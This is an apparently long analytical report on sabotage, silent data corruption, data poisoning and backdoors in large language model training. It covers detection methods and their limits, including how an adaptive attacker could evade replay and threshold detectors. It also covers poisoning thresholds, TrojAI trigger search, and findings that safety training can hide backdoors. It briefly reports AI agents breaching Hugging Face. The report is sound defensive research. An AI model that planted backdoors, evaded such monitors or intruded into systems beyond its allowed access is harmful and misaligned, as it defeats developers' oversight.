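Outsiders have also hacked AI developers. In early 2023 someone got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, and reported that the intruder had not reached the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives had told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. They may have been right, but they made that judgement without the intelligence a government agency might have had about the attacker.

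The makers of the malicious torchtriton package needed even less access, because they did not have to enter a developer's network. They could not choose their victims precisely, but one upload could reach many organizations. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a public host for models and datasets, was unusual because the intruders were OpenAI's AI agents.

### Why most of the known attackers are insiders

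The four insider cases came to light in quite different ways.

| Case | Access used | Time until discovery | What exposed it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern | Login to shared training machines | Ten days by his account; over four months by former colleagues' | Inspection of one machine, then login records | Liable for breach of contract; appeal pending |
| Beijing engineer | Old password that still worked | 17 hours | Maintenance staff noticed abnormal behaviour | Criminal conviction, upheld on appeal |
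| Ding at Google | Engineer's normal access to design files | More than 18 months | Google learned of uploads | Seven theft convictions; espionage counts overturned; appeal pending |
| Recorder at OpenAI | Entry to the office building | Two days for one device; weeks of recording alleged | Routine check of the room | Not-guilty plea; trial due in January 2027 |

One explanation for the pattern is that insiders really do attack more often. They already have passwords, know which files matter, and can act quickly on a grievance or an offer of money. An outsider has to get through several layers of defence to gain the same access.

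But insiders are also much easier to identify and prosecute. Their logins are tied to their names, their employer can question them and search their accounts, and they usually live where the police can arrest them. A trial then puts the details on the public record. Investigators may never identify an intruder who works from another country, let alone bring them to trial, and the company may see no benefit in announcing the breach.

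A simple calculation shows how much this could distort the picture. Suppose the public knows of four insider attacks and two from outside, and that an insider attack is five times as likely to become public. For every attack of each kind that the public hears about, there would then be five times as many outside attacks as insider ones. The true ratio of insider to outside attacks would be

(4 ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ 5) = 0.4

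so outside attacks would outnumber insider attacks by two and a half to one. Nobody knows the real factor, and the cases here are not a random sample. The calculation only shows that a moderate difference in publicity could reverse the apparent order. A proper test would need the developers' own counts of intrusions, including those that never reached a court.

The insiders in these cases also made mistakes that a trained spy might have avoided. Ding promoted his company to investors while he still worked at Google. Wang used his own account, and the ByteDance login records pointed to Tian. A more careful insider might not appear in the table, so even the insider cases probably underrepresent skilled attackers.

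The insider and state categories also overlap, because a state can recruit an employee. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that in 2022 a US court found a former Twitter worker, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics. Twitter was not an AI developer, but the method would work equally well at one. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to approach an engineer than to break into a cluster.

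### Why the silence about state sabotage means little

None of these cases is a confirmed act of state sabotage against a frontier training run. This is weak evidence that no such act has happened. Before the public could learn of one, the developer would have to notice it, someone would have to trace it to a state, and someone would have to announce it. If the chances of these steps are d, a and r, and they are independent, then the probability of hearing about none of k attacks is

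P(no public case) = (1 − d × a × r)^k

Suppose each step succeeds half the time, which seems generous for subtle tampering. Each attack then has a one-in-eight chance of becoming public. After five attacks, the probability that the public has heard of none would be 0.51. If developers noticed only one attack in five, that probability would rise to 0.77.

The known cases suggest that all three chances are low. If Tian's colleagues at ByteDance are right, skilled engineers spent more than two months treating sabotage as a technical fault. Prosecutors in the Ding case had identified him and had his files and business plans, but still failed to prove that he meant to help a government. Attacks also become public late, if at all. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but did not comment publicly until October, after exaggerated rumours had spread. Prosecutors gave a public account of the deletion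 in Beijing nearly two years after it happened, and the first news report of the OpenAI forum breach came more than a year after the breach.

The lack of public reports is better evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones. If a state had wiped the data for a frontier run, hundreds of employees would have known within days, and someone would probably have talked.

Under the same formula, a lack of reports is not evidence of hidden attacks. If k is zero, the probability of hearing about no attacks is exactly one, so a lack of reports always favours "no attacks" to some degree, though only slightly when detection and disclosure are poor.

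## How could sabotage be told apart from an ordinary fault?

Large training runs break down several times a day without anyone attacking them. The best-known public count comes from Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, and Herault's *Partial Detectors* reproduces its figures. In 54 days the run had 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions and the GPUs' main memory another 72, together just over half. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance 32. Wan and colleagues put the interval between hardware failures at 2.78 hours, but that figure matches the average interval between all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

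A saboteur could easily hide among so many failures. Suppose someone had stopped the Llama 3 run once a week, adding about eight interruptions to the 419. If failures arrive at random, the total typically varies by about √419, or 20, in either direction. Engineers could not have detected the extra eight from the total, so they would have had to examine individual failures.

An attacker might instead slow the whole run by slowing a single machine. *GUARD*, which presents a monitoring system for large clusters, reports that existing health checks mainly test whether a machine works correctly and often miss one that has only become slow.

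### Errors that raise no alarm

An interruption is easy to notice, but in silent data corruption a chip returns a wrong result without any sign of an error, and training continues with it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions (1.4 per cent) to silent data corruption. Google estimated that such events occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models.

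More recent figures suggest a higher rate. Lei, Zheng and colleagues report 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production training in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 3.5 million for Llama 3. The difference may come from better detection rather than worse chips, because this team ran a system that looked for corruption during training, while Meta's figure covers only corruption that interrupted the job. At the newer rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 19 hours.

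Testing the hardware before a run does not rule out ordinary faults during it. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year of use. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy chips. When engineers repeated the work that had exposed the faults, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while the rarest error appeared about once in 100 million repeats.

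The loss often fails to reveal these errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks because of silent corruption, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained the same model on both, using the same data. The software fixed the order of every calculation, so healthy machines produced results identical down to the last bit, and any difference had to come from the fault.

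The error in the gradient reached 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size on the worst machine at its worst step. Over a longer stretch of pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy machine it was paired with, but the two machines' weights drifted steadily apart. One machine ran without error for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly.

That drift did not always do harm. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on sets of multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have after a different shuffle of the training data. But on one set of questions, a late jump in the loss on one machine left a model that got every answer wrong.

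*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on much smaller models. The team, which included NVIDIA engineers, simulated circuit defects in NVIDIA's H100 GPU and collected more than 6,000 error patterns. They then reproduced these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Depending on the number format, 57 to 76 per cent of runs finished within 1 per cent of the normal perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to e raised to the power of the loss.

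Some of the other runs crashed, and some finished with a worse loss but never produced the error value that would have alerted an engineer. Tyagi and colleagues also describe gradual drift, in which the loss looked normal while the weights moved further and further from those of a fault-free run. After drifting this way, the larger model scored lower on two language tests. This is stronger evidence of hidden damage than Ma and colleagues found, though even the larger model was small and the defect kept recurring.

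The damage an error does also depends on where it enters the model. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, flipped bits in different parts of two models with 124 million and 135 million parameters. The most lasting damage came from errors in "queries" and "keys", the numbers a model uses to work out which earlier words are relevant to the current one. Those errors barely changed the loss when they occurred. Errors in several other parts made the loss jump sharply at first, but later training mostly erased the effect. An engineer who investigated only the biggest jumps would therefore miss some of the most harmful errors.

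Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, corrupted the inputs to matrix multiplications in models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Only corrupting the bits that set a number's order of magnitude measurably affected the loss. After 10,000 steps with frequent faults, the smallest model's loss was 3.61 instead of 3.50, and the largest model's was 3.34 instead of 3.26. That put training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The experiment was a stress test, with faults far more frequent than in a real cluster.

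All four teams found that the weights can move away from their correct values while the loss looks normal. None tested a frontier-scale model. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, and Ma and colleagues trained each model on a single machine, so neither experiment shows how an error spreads through thousands of machines.

### How engineers find a wrong result

The cheapest method is to set thresholds on the telemetry. Software records the loss and the size of the gradient at every step and raises an alarm when either one jumps. Altenbernd and colleagues refined this by measuring R, the typical size of the change that each step makes to the weights. Their detector raises an alarm when

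|R(now) − R(previous step)| > μ ÷ (α × √ΔG)

Here μ is the average change in R between steps early in the run, ΔG is the latest rise in the gradient's size, and α sets the sensitivity. A sudden rise in the gradient lowers the threshold, so a smaller jump in R triggers the alarm. The software then repeats the step from the same weights and data. In all three models this brought the loss back to its fault-free value and slowed training by about 1 per cent. But the experimenters switched the fault off during the repeat, whereas a machine with a permanent defect might produce the same error again.

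The detector did less well in a test by Xia and colleagues, where it slowed their models by 11 to 12 per cent and removed only about 40 per cent of the lasting effect of small faults. They were promoting their own method and used a different kind of fault, so their result does not overturn the original one, but it shows that a threshold's performance depends heavily on the setting.

Any threshold can miss an error that causes no sudden change. Zheng and colleagues showed this by altering a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1 or 10 per cent. The loss at first differed from normal by less than 5 per cent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

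A more direct method is to check selected calculations. When a computer multiplies two tables of numbers, it can also multiply the column totals of the first table by the second table. The result should match the column totals of the full product, apart from rounding. Ma and colleagues tried this on their faulty machines and could not detect the errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that those faults lay outside the multiplication circuits, where this check cannot catch them.

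Xia and colleagues instead calculate the queries and keys twice and compare short fingerprints of the results. They also watch for abnormal growth in other parts of the model and rescale the gradients so that a flipped bit does less damage. Together, these measures slowed training by 1.65 per cent on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.76 per cent on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Their figures also show that a more sensitive check raises more false alarms. At its most sensitive setting, the check for abnormal growth caught all 96 test faults on the Llama model but also raised false alarms on 16.5 per cent of healthy steps. At the setting the team chose, it raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps across the two models, but on Llama it caught 85 per cent of large faults and only 35 per cent of small ones.

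Engineers can also repeat a step on other machines. Ma and colleagues propose a spare set of machines that repeats one group's work at each step, compares the gradients, and then moves to another group. In a run with 1,000 groups, this adds about 0.1 per cent to the hardware but checks only one-thousandth of the work. This check should eventually find a machine that errs often, but would probably miss an error that occurs once.

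Repeating every calculation would double the amount of computing, though there are ways to reduce this. Many runs discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later in the same step. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) uses the second calculation to check the first. If both run on the same chip, the check will miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer twice.

The last method is to replay part of the run from a checkpoint. ByteDance's tool for this, SDCHunter, works as follows:

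1. After an alarm, it loads a recent checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves.
2. It gives both halves the same data and has them repeat fewer than 100 steps.
3. It compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between successive stages of the model. If one group of machines disagrees with the others, engineers remove it and training resumes, within an hour of the group's isolation.
4. It then compares the suspect group with a healthy one, layer by layer, until it finds the first wrong value and the GPU that produced it.

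This works only if healthy machines produce identical results, which they normally do not. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of calculations and messages, as well as the random choices, throughout production training. Zheng and colleagues report that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent and cut debugging time by 70 per cent.

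They compared their tool with other methods, both on GPUs from real incidents and on faults that they injected themselves.

| Method | Defective GPUs found | Injected faults found | Average delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on loss or gradient size | 25% | 16–17% | 109–127 steps | None |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
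| Recording and comparing every value | 100% | 100% | None | Over 1,000% |

Standard stress tests, which run artificial calculations on each GPU, missed more than 60 per cent of the defective ones. SDCHunter's perfect score covers only GPUs that engineers had already confirmed as defective, and nobody knows how many defective GPUs escaped every method. SDCHunter also starts only after something else has raised an alarm, so a fault that makes the weights drift without disturbing the loss may never lead to a replay.

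### Why most alarms would be false

All of these methods look for corrupted calculations, and none of them tests whether a person caused the corruption. Even a good test for sabotage would produce mostly false alarms if sabotage were rare. Suppose that one interruption in 10,000 is hostile, and that a test flags 99 per cent of hostile interruptions and 1 per cent of innocent ones. These figures are invented. The probability that a flagged interruption is hostile would then be

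(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. Out of a million interruptions, 100 would be hostile and the test would flag 99 of them, along with 9,999 innocent ones.

Whether this false-alarm rate matters depends on how often the developer runs the test. Over the 419 interruptions of the Llama 3 run, the test would give about four false alarms, which a security team could easily investigate. A test with the same rate, applied to each of a million training steps, would give about 10,000. Even at the much lower rate that Xia and colleagues measured, there would be about 600.

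Ten thousand false alarms would be too many for people to investigate, but software could repeat every flagged step automatically, adding only 1 per cent to the run. Most repeats would give the same answer as the original, showing that the step was unusual but correctly calculated. Engineers could then concentrate on the mismatches, though nearly all of those would still be hardware faults.

A second piece of evidence helps greatly if it is independent of the first. In the example, the flag leaves odds of about 1 to 101 that an interruption is hostile. A positive result from an independent test of equal quality would multiply those odds by 99 and bring the probability close to one-half. A second alarm from the same telemetry would not have this effect, since one disturbance can move both the loss and the gradient. A login record or an unexplained change to a file would be much more useful.

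The starting probability matters just as much. If a credible warning that a state was targeting the developer raised that probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a single flag would mean a 50 per cent chance of sabotage. Nobody knows the starting probability. The 99 per cent figure is also untested, because there is no public collection of confirmed sabotage cases on which to test a detector.

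### Why results on random faults do not carry over to an attacker

Most random faults occur where they do little harm, but an attacker can choose where and when to cause one. The high survival rates in *LLM-PRISM* are averages over thousands of simulated defects. In tests using one common number format, with a defect active at every step, the median run had a perplexity of 28.58, against a normal 28.54, but the worst 5 per cent of runs reached about 192 or more. An attacker trying to ruin a model would look for the conditions behind those worst runs, while one trying to avoid notice would look for gradual drift. The published experiments would help either attacker, because they show which parts of a model and which stages of training are most sensitive.

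Deliberate errors can also add up faster than random ones. In a simple model, independent errors of size e in random directions partly cancel, so their total after T steps is about e × √T. If an attacker adds an error of size e in the same direction at every step, the total is e × T. After 10,000 steps, the random errors would total about 100e and the deliberate ones 10,000e.

Averaging gradients across N copies of a model shrinks an error in one machine's gradient to 1/N of its size, which is one reason Tyagi and colleagues found that such errors did little harm. But if an attacker alters code that every machine runs, the same error enters every copy and averaging does not reduce it.

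The same tactic defeats comparison between machines. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one copy is healthy because GPU defects are rare and independent. If malicious code runs everywhere, all the machines produce the same wrong answer, and a replay from the checkpoint reproduces it exactly. Poisoned data has the same effect, since the machines process the bad examples correctly. Replay can show that one machine differs from the others, but it can't confirm that the shared code and data are what the developer intended.

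An attacker can also adapt to the detector. An insider may know the thresholds and stay below them, or stop interfering when a replay begins. Xia and colleagues built a system whose threshold rises and falls with recent measurements, so that normal changes do not trigger an alarm. An attacker who increased the disturbance slowly enough might raise the threshold too, though the team did not test this. An intruder who controlled the monitoring software could report normal values. None of these experiments includes an attacker who knows how the detector works.

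Fault detection is still useful against sabotage. Replay would expose crude interference with one machine, whatever its cause. A careful attacker would have to tamper with shared code or data instead, and a developer with good records can find out who made each change to them.

### Evidence of a human cause

Engineers can narrow down the cause of an error by repeating the work and changing the machine, the software version and the data one at a time to see when the error disappears. However, each result can be explained by either an ordinary fault or sabotage.

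| Result of repeating the work | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error stays with one machine | Defective GPU | Altered software on that machine | Compare its files with a trusted copy |
| Same error at the same step on every machine | Bug or bad data | Malicious code or planted data | Trace recent changes to both |
| Error at a different step each time | Intermittent defect | Program that interferes at intervals | Compare failure times with logins and running programs |
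| Error disappears with an earlier software version | Faulty update | Malicious update | Find out who wrote and approved the update |

Zheng and colleagues describe a case of the third kind. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in six of them, but not always at the same step, and two runs in between showed no problem. A bug would normally have appeared at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and found a defective GPU. Their reasoning was sound for accidents, but it would not rule out a hidden program that interfered at irregular times.

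The alleged sabotage at ByteDance would have looked like the first kind. Replay might have led the team to the failing machine much sooner, but they would still have had to inspect its files. Technicians who assumed a hardware defect might have sent the machine for repair instead.

Code changes are often the best place to look when every machine makes the same error. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a debugging method that aligns training runs bit by bit. An investigator could compare the software this way before and after an update that was not supposed to change the results. The first number that differed would point to the operation responsible, and the change record would show who made the change. This is much harder when an update is meant to change the results, as many are, because there is no exact answer to compare with.

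Access records can link failures to a person, but only after enough failures. Suppose a developer has 500 engineers, each logged in a quarter of the time, independently of the failures. The chance that a particular innocent engineer was logged in during all of five failures is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, so there is a fair chance that at least one of the 500 was logged in for all five by coincidence. After ten failures, the expected number of coincidental matches falls to about 0.0005. In practice, logins are not fully independent of failures, because on-call engineers log in to fix them, which would make the people who repair the machines look the most suspicious. Investigators should therefore count only logins that began before the trouble did.

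Several failures close together can also be suspicious. At the rate Lei and colleagues found, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 0.12 incidents of silent corruption a day. If the incidents were independent, three or more would fall on the same day only about once in ten years. But a driver update, a cooling failure or a bad batch of chips could also affect several machines at once, so engineers would need to check for these causes first. Such an accident would be less likely if the same unexplained errors appeared at sites with different chips and cooling, although a single company may not be able to make that comparison.

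To prove sabotage, investigators must show that a person caused the damage and did so deliberately. An authorized engineer can enter a destructive command by mistake, and an intruder can use that engineer's password. In the Beijing deletion case, investigators could identify Wang from the login, but not his reason for erasing the files.

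## How could poisoned data or a hidden backdoor be found?

To find poisoned data, the developer has to examine the data, the trained model, or the records that connect the two, because checks for faulty hardware cannot detect it.

Data poisoning works through the ordinary training step, in which each example moves the weights a little towards predicting that example. If a few hundred documents pair an unusual phrase with some behaviour, the model learns the pairing like any other pattern, and the phrase becomes the trigger of a backdoor. The rest of the data probably does little to undo the pairing, because hardly any other document contains the phrase.

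### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, and more for larger models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

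The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50.

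With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents it failed. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest models' data was

(250 × 1,680) ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016 per cent. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. It appeared again when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In that test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

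An outsider could plausibly plant this much text. The paper cites an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share of poisoned text that worked on the 13-billion-parameter models.

But the study does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a frontier model. Producing gibberish is much simpler than, for example, inserting subtle bugs into a particular customer's code. The study did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

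Experiments from 2026 conflict on how much of the effect of poisoned data remains after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned from poisoned public discussions to favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

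*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the opposite for a 4-billion-parameter model and a backdoor meant for AI agents. After pretraining, the attack succeeded in only 0.2 per cent of test cases, with 32 attempts at each. It succeeded in 22.5 per cent after fine-tuning on worked examples and in 20 per cent after reinforcement learning. The base model probably could not yet do the tasks that would reveal the backdoor. A developer who tested only that model would have found almost no sign of it. This was a single training run, though, and poison made up 0.1 per cent of its data, about 240 times as many tokens as in the 250-document attack.

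The number of poisoned documents needed is not strictly constant either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behaviour persisted among 400,000 clean ones, but with 500 it faded as clean data increased. One model learned nothing from 15,000 poisoned examples when they were its only training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and changes during training. The figure of 250 is therefore better evidence that a tiny share of poisoned data can matter than that any particular amount is safe or dangerous.

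### Which attacks need an insider

The poisoned models in these experiments range from one that breaks down to one that acts on someone else's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties. The table gives their assessment of these three types, of sabotage, and of swapping one set of weights for another.

| Attack | Effect on the model | Could an outsider do it? | How it might show |
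|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Less capable or less efficient | Yes, through public data | Lower test scores |
| Ideological bias | Slanted answers on many subjects | Yes, through public data | Repeated political questions |
| Basic backdoor | Harmful behaviour after a trigger | Yes, but with uncertain results | Rarely shows in ordinary tests |
| Secret loyalty | Pursues the attacker's aims without a trigger | Unclear | Model may hide its aims |
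| Model swap | Poisoned weights replace the genuine ones | Only by breaking in | File does not match its record |

A model with a secret loyalty would look for opportunities to help the attacker and adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat, but think current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to do it. They also doubt that poisoned web pages could instil such precise aims. An insider would have more control through the private post-training data, which probably gets less scrutiny. Outsiders can influence post-training by provoking bad answers from a public model and rating them highly, if the developer trains on the ratings.

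Outsiders may already have succeeded with a basic backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was then trained on it, which let users bypass the model's safety training. The account they cite is partly by Pliny himself, so it is weaker evidence than an independent investigation.

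The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) notes the view that security measures will be enough to deal with hidden loyalties, without new methods of detection. This view is most plausible for attacks that need an insider, since strict access controls and a second person's approval for each change would make these attacks much harder. It is less convincing for poisoned web pages, because the developer's own software collects them and the attacker never has to break in.

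### Screening the data

The earliest chance to stop poisoned text is before the model reads it. If a filter removes a share t of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs n of them to survive must plant

n ÷ (1 − t)

A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents would therefore raise the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne apply this reasoning to a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume 1,150 tokens per document. With the 1,680 that Souly and colleagues report, the attacker would have to plant 420 million tokens, which is still only 0.00042 per cent of the data.

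The filter would also discard good text. If it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the clean data, the developer would lose a trillion clean tokens, and only about one in 2,400 of the rejected tokens would be poisoned. Nobody could check all the rejected text by hand to find out whether an attack had happened. The filter might also mainly discard unusual but valuable material, such as code in rare programming languages.

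The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot predict what the filter will catch. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filters secret, splitting the work on them between teams, and requiring more than one person to approve changes. They also suggest planting known bad samples in the incoming data. If those samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

Some poisoned data contains nothing for a filter to recognize. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model acting as judge failed to pick out the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In "inductive backdoors", neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the data, because the model works out both by generalizing. In "subliminal learning", one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated text, provided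 both derive from the same base model. Developers increasingly train on text that models write, so they should at least record which model produced each sample.

### Searching a model for its trigger

If poisoned data gets past the filters, the developer can search the trained model for a backdoor. The largest public test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its results.

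NIST trained collections of clean and poisoned models, and research teams submitted detection software. NIST then ran the software on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. The software had to estimate the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The most successful method overall was trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that would set off the backdoor. Its best scores in selected rounds were as follows.

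| Models tested | Date | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The possible triggers for a language model are far too numerous to try. BAIT, the method that a Purdue University team used in the 2024 round, avoids this problem by searching for the planted response instead. If poisoning has taught a model to produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence tends to bring out the rest, even without the trigger. The method works in four steps:

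1. The software gives the model a set of ordinary prompts and adds a possible first word of the response.
2. It calculates which words the model considers most likely to come next, averaged over all the prompts.
3. It extends the most promising sequences word by word and drops those about which the model is too uncertain.
4. If one sequence remains very likely whatever the prompt, it flags the model as backdoored.

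In the team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from other work. However, it needs one fixed sentence to find, and a coding model that inserts a different flaw each time would not provide one.

The perfect score in the 2024 round also depended on NIST's selection rule, which admitted a poisoned model only if its trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers later took four detectors that had scored 1.00 and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, by contrast, weaker backdoors usually lowered the score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to measure the problem precisely, but an attacker who needs only occasional success could deliberately plant an unreliable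 backdoor.

TrojAI's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and worked well on many small models, but one such method scored 0.52 on the object detectors of February 2023. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large models, where a backdoor's traces are statistically insignificant.

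Some clean models had learned accidental shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, which detectors mistook for planted triggers. Detectors were also sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, so a tool tuned on one group of models could fail on another. The language models in the TrojAI round had 7 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list larger models as a gap for future research. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are so many possible inputs and the newer triggers are so subtle.

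A more recent detector from Microsoft, Trigger in the Haystack, has been used on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the tool tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorized. The tool then looks for text that recurs in those examples and ranks possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and attention. For backdoors that produce a fixed response, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

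These results are encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.8¹³, or about 5 per cent. The tool also had more difficulty with models that wrote insecure code, reconstructing a working trigger in most but not all of six cases.

A search can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that finds prompts close to the trigger. On a model that turned hostile after a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known to try related phrases next.

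### Examining the model's internal activations

An investigator with access to the weights can also watch what happens inside the model as it reads a prompt. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation a by a learned number w and adds the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant, and a high score suggests that the backdoor is active. In TrojAI's tests on language models, probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger. The average fell to 0.865 when poisoning had taught the model to give the response anywhere later in the text.

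Detection also depends on the kind of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a model that became hostile only when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. No particular word identified the trigger, and two detectors based on activations did little better than chance. The paper's own method, which does not depend on activation patterns, was almost perfect, but that result needs confirmation by other researchers and on larger models.

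Being able to detect a trigger also doesn't mean being able to control what it does. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers broke down the activations of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters into simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these were not necessarily the ones that produced the planted behaviour. The researchers already knew the triggers, whereas a developer facing a real attack would not.

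The main limitation of all these methods is that they need a prompt that activates the backdoor, which the developer probably won't have before release. Probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where they could raise an alarm when the attacker uses the trigger.

### Testing the model's behaviour

A developer can also test a model simply by asking it questions. This works well for ideological bias, which appears across many subjects. If a model gave a slanted answer to one question in 20, then 60 independent questions would reveal at least one such answer with probability

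1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Asking a model random questions is a poor way to find a backdoor triggered by a secret passphrase. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion three-token sequences, so random questions would almost certainly miss the right one. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that behavioural tests alone are unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties, and recommend also testing the weights at every stage of training.

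Training a model to behave well under hostile questioning can make a backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues summarize a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others built backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. Standard safety training failed, and hostile questioning sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour without removing it.

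Since no test can certify a model as clean, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what a suspect model could do. An organization can restrict it to narrow tasks, run it in an isolated environment and monitor its output. It could also have models from different developers check one another's work, since an attacker would then have to compromise several companies.

### Signed checkpoints and provenance

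Detection is easier when the developer can prove which files went into a model and who approved them. Provenance records provide this proof using two standard tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

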